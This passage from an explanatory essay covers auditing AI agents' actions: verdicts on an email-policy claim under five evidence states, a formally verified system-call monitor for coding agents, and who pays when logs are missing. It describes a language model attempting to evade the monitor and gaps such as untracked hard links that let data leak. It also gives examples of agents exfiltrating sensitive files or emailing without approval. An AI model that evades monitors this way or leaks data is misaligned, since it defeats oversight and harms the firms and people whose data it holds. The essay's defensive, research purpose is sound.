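Naming the records in advance also reveals gaps while there is still time to fill them. An auditor who asks for the gateway's log in April cannot get it if the firm never kept one. The idea comes from assurance engagements, in which a practitioner checks a company's statement against set criteria. Before accepting an engagement, the practitioner asks whether the criteria are suitable and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained.

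### The March emails

The decision rule for the March claim has three results. The claim is *contradicted* if the records show that the agent sent an email that violated P-7. Showing this requires a complete grant log for the relevant period, because the violation consists of a missing grant. The claim is *supported* if the records show that the auditor has seen every email the claim covers and that each one complied. In all other cases the claim is *undetermined*, and the auditor names the missing record.

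Zhao and colleagues apply this rule to five states of the evidence. The last column gives the verdict when an auditor considers each state separately.

| State | Evidence | Finding on the email | March claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agent's configuration only | None | Undetermined |
| B | Three matching records of one email | Complied | Undetermined |
| C | Chat confirmation and delivery, but no grant in a complete log | Violation | Contradicted |
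| D | No grant named, and the server's log for that hour lost | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| E | Four deliveries at the gateway, three in the agent's signed log | Undetermined for the fourth | Undetermined |

In State A, the configuration lets the agent email any domain and includes an approval step. From this, the auditor can tell that the agent has more freedom than it needs, since its task involves only one outside lawyer. But the configuration does not record emails, so the auditor cannot tell what the agent sent in March or whether the approval step worked.

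In State B, the server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user approved a grant for a particular recipient and attachment. The agent's log names this grant, and the gateway delivered the email four seconds after the approval. The recipient and hash match in all three records, and the gateway computed its hash independently, so this email complied. The whole claim would be supported only if the gateway's log were complete and the auditor could match every other delivery to a grant in the same way.

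State C concerns an email to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation under the user's name, but no grant. The gateway's log records the delivery, and the server's complete log has no grant that covers it, so the email is a violation. One violation contradicts a claim about every email, so gaps elsewhere in the records don't matter. If the server's log were incomplete, the same email would be undetermined.

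That is what happens in State D, where the firm lost an hour of the grant log while moving its storage. The agent's entry lists no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records. The person may have approved the email during the lost hour, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor should instead report the missing hour as a separate failure.

In state E, the gateway's log contains an additional email but does not show who sent it. The server has no grant for this email, so it would be a violation if the agent sent it. The gateway could settle this by recording which program submitted each message. Since nobody outside the firm has an earlier fingerprint of the agent's log, the firm could have rewritten the whole log and signed it again.

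If the gateway recorded the sender and the grant log never lost entries, the combined records would reveal every violation of P-7 by an email that passed through the gateway. This certificate does not cover State E, where the gateway does not record the sender, or State D, where the grant log has lost entries.

The verdict "contradicted" also does not show how common violations are. A firm with one violation among 10,000 emails gets the same verdict as a firm with 5,000. Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave out materiality, the auditors' term for whether an error is large enough to matter, so a useful report would add the number of violations and of undetermined emails. They have not yet tested their method, but they propose planting known violations in complete records, deleting parts of the records, and counting how often auditors still reach the correct verdict.

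### Proving that the policy is right

Perfect records cannot make up for a badly written policy. P-7 covers only emails with attachments, so an agent that pastes a confidential document into the body of an email complies with the policy. Whether a policy achieves its purpose needs a separate certificate.

Sistla and colleagues provide one for *Tether* (November 2026), their monitor for the system calls of coding agents. *Tether* first runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It translates the system calls into abstract actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and lets the command take effect only if the policy allows all of them. It also labels every file, from "public" through "internal" and "sensitive" to "secret", and keeps one such label for everything the agent has seen.

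For example, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside site, copies a sensitive inventory over the report, then runs the same upload command again. *Tether* allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the copy gave the report the label "sensitive".

The policy in their experiments has 24 rules and many exceptions, so a mistake would be easy to miss. The researchers therefore wrote down seven invariants, which are shorter statements of what the policy is meant to guarantee. One is that secret data never reaches the agent. Another is that the agent cannot gain higher privileges after seeing sensitive, secret or untrusted data. For a policy $\Pi$, a starting state $S_0$ and a condition $\psi_{\text{bad}}$ that should never arise, the statement to prove is

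$$\forall \bar a,\ \neg\psi_{\text{bad}}\bigl(\mathrm{exec}_\Pi(S_0,\bar a)\bigr),$$

where $\bar a$ is any finite sequence of abstract actions and $\mathrm{exec}_\Pi(S_0,\bar a)$ is the state after the policy has handled them. Testing can cover only some of these sequences. The proof covers sequences of every length, because it works by induction: the invariant is true at the start, and no action that the policy allows can make it false.

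The core of the induction for secret data is that the agent's own label never reaches "secret". The label starts at "sensitive" or below, and only two actions can raise it, reading a resource and receiving data from the network. The policy blocks both when the data is secret. Copying a secret file does not get around this, because the copy is secret too.

A language model writes the proofs, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verifies them, so nobody has to trust the model. If the policy breaks an invariant, the model instead looks for a sequence of actions that shows the violation. The researchers rechecked the invariants whenever they revised the policy. Companies could likewise recheck detectability certificates after each change to an agent's tools or log.

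The proof starts from abstract actions, so it assumes that *Tether* has correctly translated the system calls into those actions. If the translation misses a copy, the second upload in the example goes through, even though every theorem about the policy is still true. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation but did not prove it correct. They generated random flows of data between files, carried them out with many different shell commands, and compared the monitor's decisions with the correct ones. They also had a language model try to evade the monitor on ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of the monitor as they fixed gaps that proofs about the policy could not have revealed, such as a failure to track hard links (second names for the same file).

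The guarantee also depends on the labels. If nobody marks a file as secret, the policy treats it like any other file. And the proof doesn't cover the log that an auditor will read later. If the log records only that the agent used the shell three times, the auditor can't distinguish a run in which the agent leaked the inventory from one in which it uploaded harmless reports.

### What the verdicts leave open

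None of these verdicts establishes what anyone intended. The user in State C may have meant to send the document to the press and thought that clicking "confirm" was enough. The email still violated P-7, because the policy requires a grant. The agent's intentions are no easier to infer from the records, as the investigators of the 2026 incidents found.

A valid grant does not show that the approver understood it either. Zhao and colleagues recommend approving actions in limited batches, since people who must approve every action separately may stop paying attention. But a long batch can have the same effect.

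Whether an agent complied with a company's policy doesn't settle whether its actions were legal or created legal liability. The March claim also covers only one kind of action in one month. It can be true even if the agent sent false information in an approved document or deleted the wrong files, so evidence for it would not show that the agent was safe, even in March.

### Who should bear the cost of a silent record

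An auditor can leave a case undetermined, but a court or an insurer has to decide who pays. Zhao and colleagues leave open who that should be when the record doesn't show whether a violation occurred.

The case for charging the company that runs the agent rests largely on incentives. In State C, the company loses because its grant log is complete. If it had lost the log for that hour, the verdict would have been "undetermined". A company that pays nothing for undetermined cases therefore benefits from losing evidence. The insurance rule of Hua and colleagues removes this benefit by settling missing records against the provider. The company can also usually decide what to record, while the victim often cannot see the log.

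*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent group set up by the European Commission, makes a similar proposal. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the group wanted producers to build logging into their technology where this is proportionate. If the log is missing or the victim cannot get access to it, the group wanted courts to presume the facts that the log was needed to prove, unless the defendant shows otherwise.

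EU law now contains a narrower rule. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. According to the National Law Review, it covers software and the loss of data, and courts will presume that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". Otherwise, according to a European Parliament summary, the injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The presumption helps against a manufacturer that withholds its logs, but by itself it does much less against one that never kept any. The expert group's proposal would have closed this gap.

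There are also good reasons not to treat missing records as a sign of guilt. The firm in State D may only have botched a storage migration. If every gap counts against companies, they will record as much as they can, including customers' messages and employees' activity. The expert group recognized this problem and wanted the duty to log to reflect costs and other people's rights. A rule that favors claimants also attracts people who hope the company has lost its records, which is one reason users in the insurance scheme must post a bond.

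It is probably fairest to keep the verdict separate from the payment. The auditor reports "undetermined", and a rule agreed in advance makes the company pay if it has lost a record it had promised to keep. Companies could respond by promising fewer records, but customers would see this before signing a contract. The employee who clicked "confirm", however, controls neither the grant log nor the gateway, so if the company loses those records, the loss should not count against the employee.
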